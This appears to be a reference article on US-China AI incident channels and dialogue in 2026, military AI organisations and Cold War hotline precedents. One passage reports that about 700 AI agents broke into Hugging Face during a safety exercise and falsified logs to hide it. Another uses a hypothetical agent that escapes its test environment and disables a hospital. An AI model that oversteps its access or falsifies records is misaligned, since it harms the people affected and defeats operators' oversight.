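# Government Channels on AI Safety Between Major Powers, and Dedicated Military AI Organisations

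## The kinds of channel and the kinds of military body

A government channel on AI safety is a standing arrangement through which states tell one another about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). It may be a telephone line, a duty to give notice or a series of meetings. Several states have also built organisations to develop or direct AI for their armed forces, and a rival state has to interpret both those organisations and what it is told through the channel.

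On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a line for telling each other about AI incidents (the incident channel) and hold official talks on AI's risks and benefits (the US-China AI dialogue). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would send.

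Trump had also proposed an "AI Force" that month, which Graham (2026) covered before the summit in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*. By 4 October the proposal had become a civilian task force. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers a separate military command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September.

The terms "channel" and "force" are both used loosely. A channel can be a telephone line that neither side is required to answer or part of a treaty with inspectors, and a body with "force" in its name may command no soldiers.

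### Models, agents and "super intelligence"

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Governments that want to attach duties to the label need a more stable definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA will use a secret benchmark. This complicates diplomacy, because a secret test is hard to share with a rival. In the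 Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said he expected the American and Chinese governments to try to agree on a definition of a frontier model.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Its operator gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands, and the agent works out the steps. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but whether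 this was loss of control depends on how quickly the operators could have stopped them once they noticed. A rule triggered by loss of control would have to specify how quickly operators must be able to stop a system.

"Super intelligence" now has two meanings. In the AI field it refers to a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explained. In American official usage it has meant AI since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Older regulations and contracts keep their wording.

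The order defines SI as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*) already calls artificial intelligence. That section covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, which includes film recommendation programs as well as frontier models. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a lawyers' note on Mondaq, likewise concluded that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the range of technologies covered by federal law. That range could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that would reflect the greater capabilities the order describes.

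Trump has since said that the US Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the incident channel is for "SI incidents". The fact sheet came out four days before the order, so the order's definition may not apply. If it does, a faulty credit score is an SI incident, so the term sets no threshold and the two governments would have to write their own.

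### What the channels are for

Three dangers make up most of the case for having channels at all.

One risk is that a country mistakes an accident for an attack. When software from abroad breaks into its computers, investigators may be able to trace where it came from, but they cannot tell from the logs whether the break-in was intended. An AI agent that has escaped from a test can look much like a hacking unit. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so an explanation is worth more if the two sides have agreed beforehand what evidence should come with it.

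Another danger is that the two governments respond too late to a threat they share. Companies in both countries use much of the same software and the same internet, so an AI agent that has broken into one hospital or power company may soon break into others. The government that notices first has information the other needs, but without a channel it has no established way to pass it on. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing cited the Hugging Face episode as a reason sustained communication had become more important.

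Another risk is that a conflict escalates faster than people can follow. Armed forces want AI partly because it shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military has sought this advantage. Without clear limits, Liao said, commanders under wartime pressure could start to rely on a machine's recommendations. If both sides did so, each could respond to the other's moves before anyone had reviewed the first one. Liao conceded that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war are still lacking. The evidence for this risk is thinner than for accidents, which have happened, and a telephone line between officials helps least when events move too fast for people to respond.

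### Five forms of contact

Forms of contact between states differ in how much they oblige the parties to do. To illustrate, suppose a company in Country A is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and disables a hospital's computers in Country B. Doctors lose their patients' records, and B's investigators trace the intrusion to A. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described a similar case to VOA as the sort of incident the two governments would probably focus on.

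**A hotline** is a standing link that lets leaders or military commanders reach each other quickly in a crisis. It saves the hours diplomats would spend finding the right person and a secure connection. Neither side has to call, answer or tell the truth. In the hospital case, B's leader could ask A's leader whether the intrusion was deliberate before deciding how to respond. But A's leader can only share what A's government knows, and if the company has kept quiet, an honest answer might be that the government hasn't heard of the intrusion.

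**A notification agreement** is a promise to tell the other side about defined events, by a defined route and within a defined time. It leaves officials much less discretion than a hotline does. Officials in A would not have to debate whether a call would be embarrassing, because the agreement would already list "an agent has disabled a hospital" among the events that require notice. They might have twelve hours to send a notice describing the agent and how it got in, which B could use to protect its other hospitals. A late or missing notice would breach the agreement.

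Triolo told VOA that for such an agreement, both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on the threshold for notifying each other. A notice does not stop the agent, and a government that doesn't want to send one can always argue that the incident fell just below the threshold.

**A regular dialogue** is a series of scheduled meetings between officials. The two sides can use it to agree in advance on what counts as an incident and who in each capital handles one, and to review what happened afterwards, but it is no use during the incident itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the same VOA report, thought the realistic early goal was just to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI.

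**A confidence-building measure** is a step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that dialogue could serve as one, and the term often covers hotlines and notices too. Measures that fit no other category include publishing the rules for risky tests and inviting foreign observers to an exercise. If A had already published how its companies must isolate agents under test, and had shown B's experts the arrangements, B would have some reason to believe that the hospital was harmed because a safeguard failed. But A could drop the practice at any time, or publish one set of rules and follow another.

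**A binding limit with verification** is a legal obligation to refrain from something, with a way for each party to check that the other is complying. The familiar model is the nuclear arms treaties that capped missiles and let inspectors count them. For AI, the limit might ban the use of internet-connected machines to test agents that can break into computer systems. Of the five forms, this one bears most directly on whether the agent reaches the hospital. If the agent reached it anyway, B could ask for an inspection, whereas under the other forms B would have only A's word. But each side has to let the other look inside laboratories it regards as strategic assets, and governments that will readily accept a telephone line may well refuse that.

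A human-control pledge is a commitment that people will take certain military or nuclear decisions. It can resemble a binding limit but lack the written terms and means of checking that make one work. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this pledge. The public therefore has no text to judge conduct against, and no sign of a way to check it.

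The incident channel falls between a hotline and a notification agreement. Berkowitz reported that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Bessent has described it as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which sounds more like notification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. Until they list the events that require a warning and set a time limit for sending it, "hotline" is probably the safer description.

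The AI safety channel is also separate from the link between the two militaries. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's Foreign Ministry said after the September summit that the two sides would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Different offices would presumably handle a problem with a hospital's computers and a collision between warships.

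### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and talks between experts who do not speak for their governments Track II. Only Track I talks can commit a state to anything, so their participants speak cautiously, knowing that the other side may treat any remark as an official position. People in Track II talks can try out a definition or admit a weakness without binding anyone, and they can keep meeting when relations between the governments are bad.

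The talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 were Track I, and they also showed how such talks can go wrong. Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticised. On the unofficial side, Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, has worked with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Unofficial experts like these could have worked through the hospital case years in advance and given officials a draft threshold, but on the night itself they could do little more than telephone people they know.

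### Four kinds of government body

What can happen after an alert depends on the powers of the recipient's organisation. The table follows American practice. Other countries divide the work differently, but most have something close to each type.

| Body | Who creates it | What it commands | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed service | Congress, by law | The people it recruits, trains and equips, until it assigns them to a combatant command | Congress, through the service's own budget accounts |
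| Combatant command | The president, acting through the defence secretary | Forces from several services, for a region or a type of mission | Mostly the services, out of their budgets |
| Interagency task force | The president or the heads of departments | Usually no forces; it coordinates agencies that keep their own powers | Mostly the member agencies, which also lend the staff |
| Technical office in a defence ministry | Usually the minister or secretary | Engineers, contracts and testing, but no troops | A line in the ministry's budget |

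Armed services and combatant commands are the kinds of military body most easily confused. The United States created one of each for space in 2019. The Space Force is a service, which recruits and trains specialists and buys their satellites. Space Command directs military operations in space, using people supplied by the Space Force and other services. Space Command was the newest of the 11 combatant commands when Hegseth announced another in September 2026, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

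Some bodies fit more than one category. Hegseth described the new Autonomous Warfare Command as a "four-star combatant command with service-like authorities", as quoted in The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). Special Operations Command is a precedent, since it directs forces but also trains them and buys their special equipment from its own budget. The term "task force" is also broad. The Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401 exists to counter drones, a much narrower and more military job than the label alone would suggest.

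The AI Force is the clearest case of a misleading name. It sounded like a new military service modelled on the Space Force, but it became an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). A foreign military planner who relied on the name would have prepared for the wrong thing. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists duties that include dealing with consumers, religious organisations and industry. Bessent, who pressed for the incident channel in the meetings before the summit, is also a member of the task force, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

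The agent in the hospital case belonged to a company, and a combatant command has no authority over a company's test. If the agent had belonged to Country A's military, a combatant command might have been able to order its operators to shut it down. A technical office could help read the logs. A task force could bring the regulators and the company into one room, but it could compel action only through its member agencies' legal powers. An armed service could do little beyond lending specialists.

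## What earlier hotlines and notification agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their first direct line in 1963 and added several others over the next 25 years. The United States and China opened their first in 1998, and their lines have a less consistent record. These arrangements are the best evidence of how the AI incident channel might perform, even though nearly all dealt with missiles, warships and aircraft.

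### The hotline between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

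The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), a brief text signed by the United States and the Soviet Union, provides a link for emergencies but does not define an emergency. American negotiators had wanted the term left undefined, arguing that there was no need to specify in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link. The "red telephone", as it became known, was a teleprinter connection. Typed messages went by cable between Washington and Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve, and each side wrote in its own language. Each government chose the agency that ran its end and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply.

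Leaders have used the hotline sparingly, mostly when other countries were at war. Nobody used it in the weeks of mounting tension before Israel fought its Arab neighbours in June 1967, but during the war Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages. President Johnson used the line to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean and to assure the Soviets that he too was trying to restrain Israel. But Premier Alexei Kosygin also used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at this one critical moment.

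Later messages were not much more reassuring. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent one during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure", and President Carter claimed that his toughest message in office went over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The hotline served its purpose of getting a text to the right person fast, but it could not make the text reassuring. Its speed also had a drawback. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whose research Miller cites, found that in 1967 the leaders failed to take account of an important meeting between diplomats because news of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages.

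### Notices, and offices to send them

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents added a list of events that each side must report, which the hotline lacked. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. These duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so the sender must still judge whether it could. Each side must also give advance notice of any planned missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction, which requires almost no judgement. The agreement created no staff of its own, and the two sides send urgent notices mainly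 over the hotline and others by whatever route the sender prefers.

Launch notifications have proved durable. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a fuller agreement on them in 1988, and *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement still operates, although Washington and Moscow no longer have any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. More ambitious schemes did worse. A planned Joint Data Exchange Center, for example, failed amid disputes over missile defence and trust.

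By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union also had offices to handle these notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the idea partly to the crises of 1983, which led Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner to sponsor a resolution on nuclear risk the following year. Each government set up a centre in its capital under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), and a satellite link separate from the hotline carried documents between them. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry in Moscow. At first only two kinds of message were required, both about missile launches, though either side could send others as a sign of good will. Later treaties added more required messages.

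Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre around the clock, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The 1987 agreement requires representatives of the two centres to meet at least once a year. In March 2004 two Russian watch officers spent time with their American counterparts in Washington, and a return visit was planned, as Johnson (2004) reported in *U.S., Russian Nuclear Risk Watch Officers Begin Exchange Program*.

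Traffic grew from 1,800 messages between the superpowers in 1988 to 15,000 notifications in 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), although by then the American centre served many more countries and treaties. Most of this was paperwork about weapons, and according to the State Department's notes on the agreement, the centres were never meant to manage crises. They did so at least once, on 11 September 2001, when the attack on the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as the United States was raising its forces' alert level. The Washington centre's watch officers were already on duty and used their line to Russia every day. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, describes how the centre told the Russian Defence Ministry that the higher alert level was "not directed at Russia".

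The same line's later history shows that a staff can do little when its government wants to share less. Until March 2023, Russia sent more than 1,000 messages a year, nearly all of them under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had suspended the treaty, and it then stopped sending the messages the treaty required. American officials expected the total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level, leaving only occasional notices of missile launches. Yet Hammer found that Russia kept staffing its centre and answering routine communications.

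In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended this kind of arrangement to cyber incidents. It is the closest precedent for an AI channel in subject matter, since it deals with events inside computers that might look like attacks. There is little public evidence of its use. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the American centre was still handling notices about international cyber incidents in December 2024. But the centre exchanges messages with dozens of governments, so those notices may not have included any from Moscow.

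### The navies' agreement

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, while making close passes over the American aircraft carrier USS Essex. Two weeks earlier, Soviet warships had collided with an American destroyer. These incidents led to the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which naval staffs negotiated in two nine-day sessions, well away from politics, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

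Most of the agreement is about conduct. Ships must keep clear of each other and may not stage mock attacks, and pilots must be careful around the other side's vessels. FAS also lists a duty to give three to five days' warning of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the navies' duty to exchange information about collisions, damage and other incidents at sea. The US Navy reports through the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy through the American attaché in Moscow. Naval officers run the system and meet every year to review it.

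*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious clash. The general easing of tensions in those years probably helped, and the rules of conduct may have mattered more than the exchange of reports.

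The evidence for the annual review is stronger. In April 1980, four months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser talked his superiors out of it. He warned that a delay would let the Soviets argue that the Americans had broken the agreement, and said the review was the place to complain. The delegation flew to Moscow in May but declined the lavish social programme. Three years later Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the reviews, "those practices stopped", and that the US Navy had changed how its own aircraft approached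 Soviet bombers.

The agreement has since become dated. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, noted that the two navies held a review as late as July 2017. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia has long wanted fixed minimum distances, which the US Navy opposes. After 45 years of meetings, the two sides had still not settled the question.

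### Washington and Beijing

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as 1971, but the two governments did not agree on one until April 1998. In January of that year they had signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up meetings to consult on safety at sea and in the air but lacked the detailed rules of conduct in the American-Soviet naval agreement.

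The first big test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The two countries did not use the maritime agreement until much later. Pedrozo, who helped negotiate it, records a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who surveyed past failures just before the September 2026 summit, lists the collision among the incidents that set off a major pullback from dialogue.

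A faster procedure might not have helped much, because the two governments disagreed about whether the plane should have been there. Pedrozo points out that the Soviet Union and the United States had both wanted freedom to sail and fly anywhere on the high seas. China, however, regards American surveillance off its coast as a threat to its security. Safer encounters also make such flights easier to continue, which may give Beijing a reason to keep the arrangements weak.

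In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending several military dialogues and its talks on law enforcement and climate change. Regular military talks did not resume until 2024.

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon, which Washington said was spying, crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such incidents. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks the same could happen to a hotline call during a politically sensitive AI incident.

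China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in 2024 it notified the United States and other countries of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. Alberque and colleagues see the 2024 notice as a possible change of course. But China has so far resisted a formal launch notification agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the danger of giving away intelligence.

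The Chinese and American militaries are meeting regularly again. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, officers met in Shanghai for three days under the maritime agreement, following a round in Hawaii in May. They reviewed how both militaries had applied their rules for air and sea encounters, and chose topics for 2027. That same week, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms at a summit with the American and Russian leaders in Shenzhen.

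This is encouraging, but the meetings took place while relations were good. China suspended scheduled military talks of this kind in 2022.

### Why some lines carried messages and others did not

Hotlines that are used often seem to be the most reliable. The line that the American and Russian air operations centres used over Syria handled as many as ten or twelve calls a day, according to Miller. When officers talk that often, they know that the equipment works and who will answer, and nobody reads much into a single call. On a line reserved for emergencies, making or answering any call is a political event. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

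The rank of the person contacted also affects how easily they can respond. Watch officers and naval attachés can pass on a notice without deciding their country's position on it. Austin was calling a minister, and anything the minister said would have been a statement of policy. The 1963 hotline reaches heads of government, who rank higher still but don't need anyone's permission to reply.

Narrow triggers have a mixed record. They clearly suit launches, where the rule leaves officials little to argue about. But the hotline has no defined trigger, and leaders exchanged 20 messages on it in 1967. A list of triggering events probably helps most in the middle cases, where an official could plausibly keep quiet and needs a reason to speak up.

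These arrangements work only with political permission. Russia's centre had staff, equipment and a treaty, but its messages still stopped when Moscow suspended New START. A standing obligation can make it harder for a government to withhold permission, as the argument over the 1980 naval review illustrates, but cannot prevent it from doing so.

The causation may also run the other way. Washington and Moscow may have built up routine traffic because they already badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, in which case copying the routine would not reproduce the result. With so few cases, it is hard to tell. The best evidence that the routine itself helps comes from after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Relations collapsed and most data sharing stopped, but the two centres stayed in contact and the launch notices continued.

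### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Giving notice of a missile test launch is easy because the armed forces that own the missile plan the test in advance and know there is something to report. Launches are also few, and the other side has warning systems built to detect them, so a missing notice would stand out.

AI incidents have almost none of these features. Nobody schedules them, and they usually begin on a private company's computers, out of sight of both governments. If Beijing received no notice of an American incident, it could not tell whether Washington was hiding it or didn't know about it. Ignorance would be a much less believable excuse for failing to report a missile launch.

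The accident clauses of 1971 look like a better model than the launch notices because they cover unexpected events. But they also require the side whose weapon is involved to immediately try to make it harmless or destroy it. A government can promise to do that with its own warhead, but to promise it for a company's AI agent, which may have copied itself onto servers in several countries, it would need legal power over the company and a practical way to stop the agent.

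In some ways the naval agreement is the closer comparison. Encounters at sea were frequent and ambiguous, and the people involved were far from their capitals. The yearly review let the two navies deal with patterns of behaviour that no single report would have revealed. But the ships belonged to the states that had signed. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable. Two of them were commercial cargo ships, which tried to snag the cable it was towing and then stopped in its path. Pedrozo argues that an agreement between navies would not have applied to the cargo ships. Without the domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers a first step, AI companies would fall outside an agreement between governments in much the same way.

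The simplest use of a hotline, telling a nervous rival that something is not an attack, carries over best to AI. Such a message is easy to send, and the one sent in September 2001 did not require either side to share secrets. But Russia could check that message against what its own satellites and radars showed of American forces. If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent loose in Chinese networks had escaped by accident, Beijing could check the claim only against the traces in its own systems and whatever the company agreed to hand over.

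## Government talks on AI from 2023 to late 2026

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel almost three years after they promised to talk about AI. Only two official sessions devoted to AI in that time have become public, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The presidents settled most other matters at summits, and the accounts each government published afterwards often differ on what was agreed.

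### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They promised to start intergovernmental talks on AI and to cooperate more on narcotics and climate change, as Xu reported in *Xi, Biden tackle pressing issues* (2023). They issued no joint statement. After the meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave reporters Beijing's version, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023).

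According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang appeared convinced at Woodside that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. China therefore seems to have wanted a channel from the start of the talks, which makes its conduct six months later harder to explain.

In April 2024 Wang met Secretary of State Antony Blinken in Beijing, and they agreed to speed up work on what the presidents had decided, according to *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The AI delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, and Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

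The Americans came to Geneva to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated this worry as academic and soon turned to American export controls, which limit the chips China can buy. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Chinese state radio, describes the exchange as "constructive" and lists its topics as technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI's development. China also said it was willing to work with other countries on a global framework and standards for AI, and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The two delegations published no joint text and announced no date for a second session.

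Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for the Chinese response. He said Beijing regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", and that China's leaders cared less than Washington about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese policy concentrates on using AI in factories and services, which made loss of control seem remote.

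Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second explanation. He says Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and the heads of China's top laboratories complain openly that they lack the computing power to keep up. If he is right, Beijing understood the risk and chose not to discuss it. The makeup of the Chinese delegation doesn't settle the question, because foreign-policy officials facing American technical experts would have had little to say about AI escaping human control, whatever their government privately believed.

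Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US election. They agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, gives the Geneva session some credit for the agreement. That is plausible, although the delegations never met again.

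### The lapse, and Mythos

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue, but found that it had little interest and a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI. The newsletter describes a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety, counted from the Geneva meeting, so about eight months of it fell under Biden. The talks had already stalled before the change of administration, though that change explains why they did not resume in 2025.

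Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, brought the two governments back to talks. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and health systems. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

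Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it has with China in other sensitive areas. The official said the channel's level of formality was "yet to be determined".

Mythos probably explains much of this. The timing fits, and the model gave each government a different reason to talk, since Washington could imagine a similar model in hostile hands and Beijing knew that an American company already had one. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that policymakers in Washington gave formal talks with China on AI governance almost no backing, because they saw AI as a race with a single winner. Semafor found some people who valued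 a channel but distrusted China and others who thought a dialogue could backfire, and the split did not follow party lines.

Chinese commentators later said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). The conference cannot have been the original reason, since American officials had been seeking a channel since at least May.

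### The Beijing summit and the move to the trade teams

Trump and Xi met in Beijing between 13 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a daily briefing, in answer to a question, that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo on promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving the whole international community. The statement does not mention an incident channel.

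Bessent gave the subject more weight, ranking talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He told CNBC that the aim was to develop best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. This was narrower than Guo's description and concerned a danger from third parties, which two rivals can discuss without accusing each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in May the presidents had discussed the idea of an official dialogue without formalising it.

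Diplomats had run the Geneva session, but in 2026 tariff negotiators under Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng took over the talks. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing when the new arrangement was still unsettled, considered this practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. They also expected the change to shift the talks towards export controls and the governance of models.

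Bessent and He Lifeng also have tariffs, rare earths and farm trade to settle, so either side can exchange progress on AI for progress elsewhere. A trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, even if neither government had a complaint about AI. But the two men have a strong reason to keep meeting, which the Geneva delegations lacked.

By July, officials were planning a session for September, before Xi's return visit. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation, but that the dates, agenda and other participants were not yet settled. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but the plan for the session remained in place.

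### New York, 20 September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Afterwards, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer beside him, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

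Bessent also said that the dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might be in about two months, according to Lim and Kok, but he did not explain how the notification system would work. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told them that nobody expected one meeting to solve every problem and that the substance would come after trust grew. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed that a notification mechanism was readily achievable, but he doubted whether the governments would use it well and noted that the plan included no role for private companies.

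On 24 September, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI as the lead officials of the existing trade consultations, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). On 28 September, the ministry added that they had exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry describes the consensus on AI as an outcome of the trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, so the negotiators had apparently agreed on the main points before the presidents' talks.

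### The two texts of September 2026

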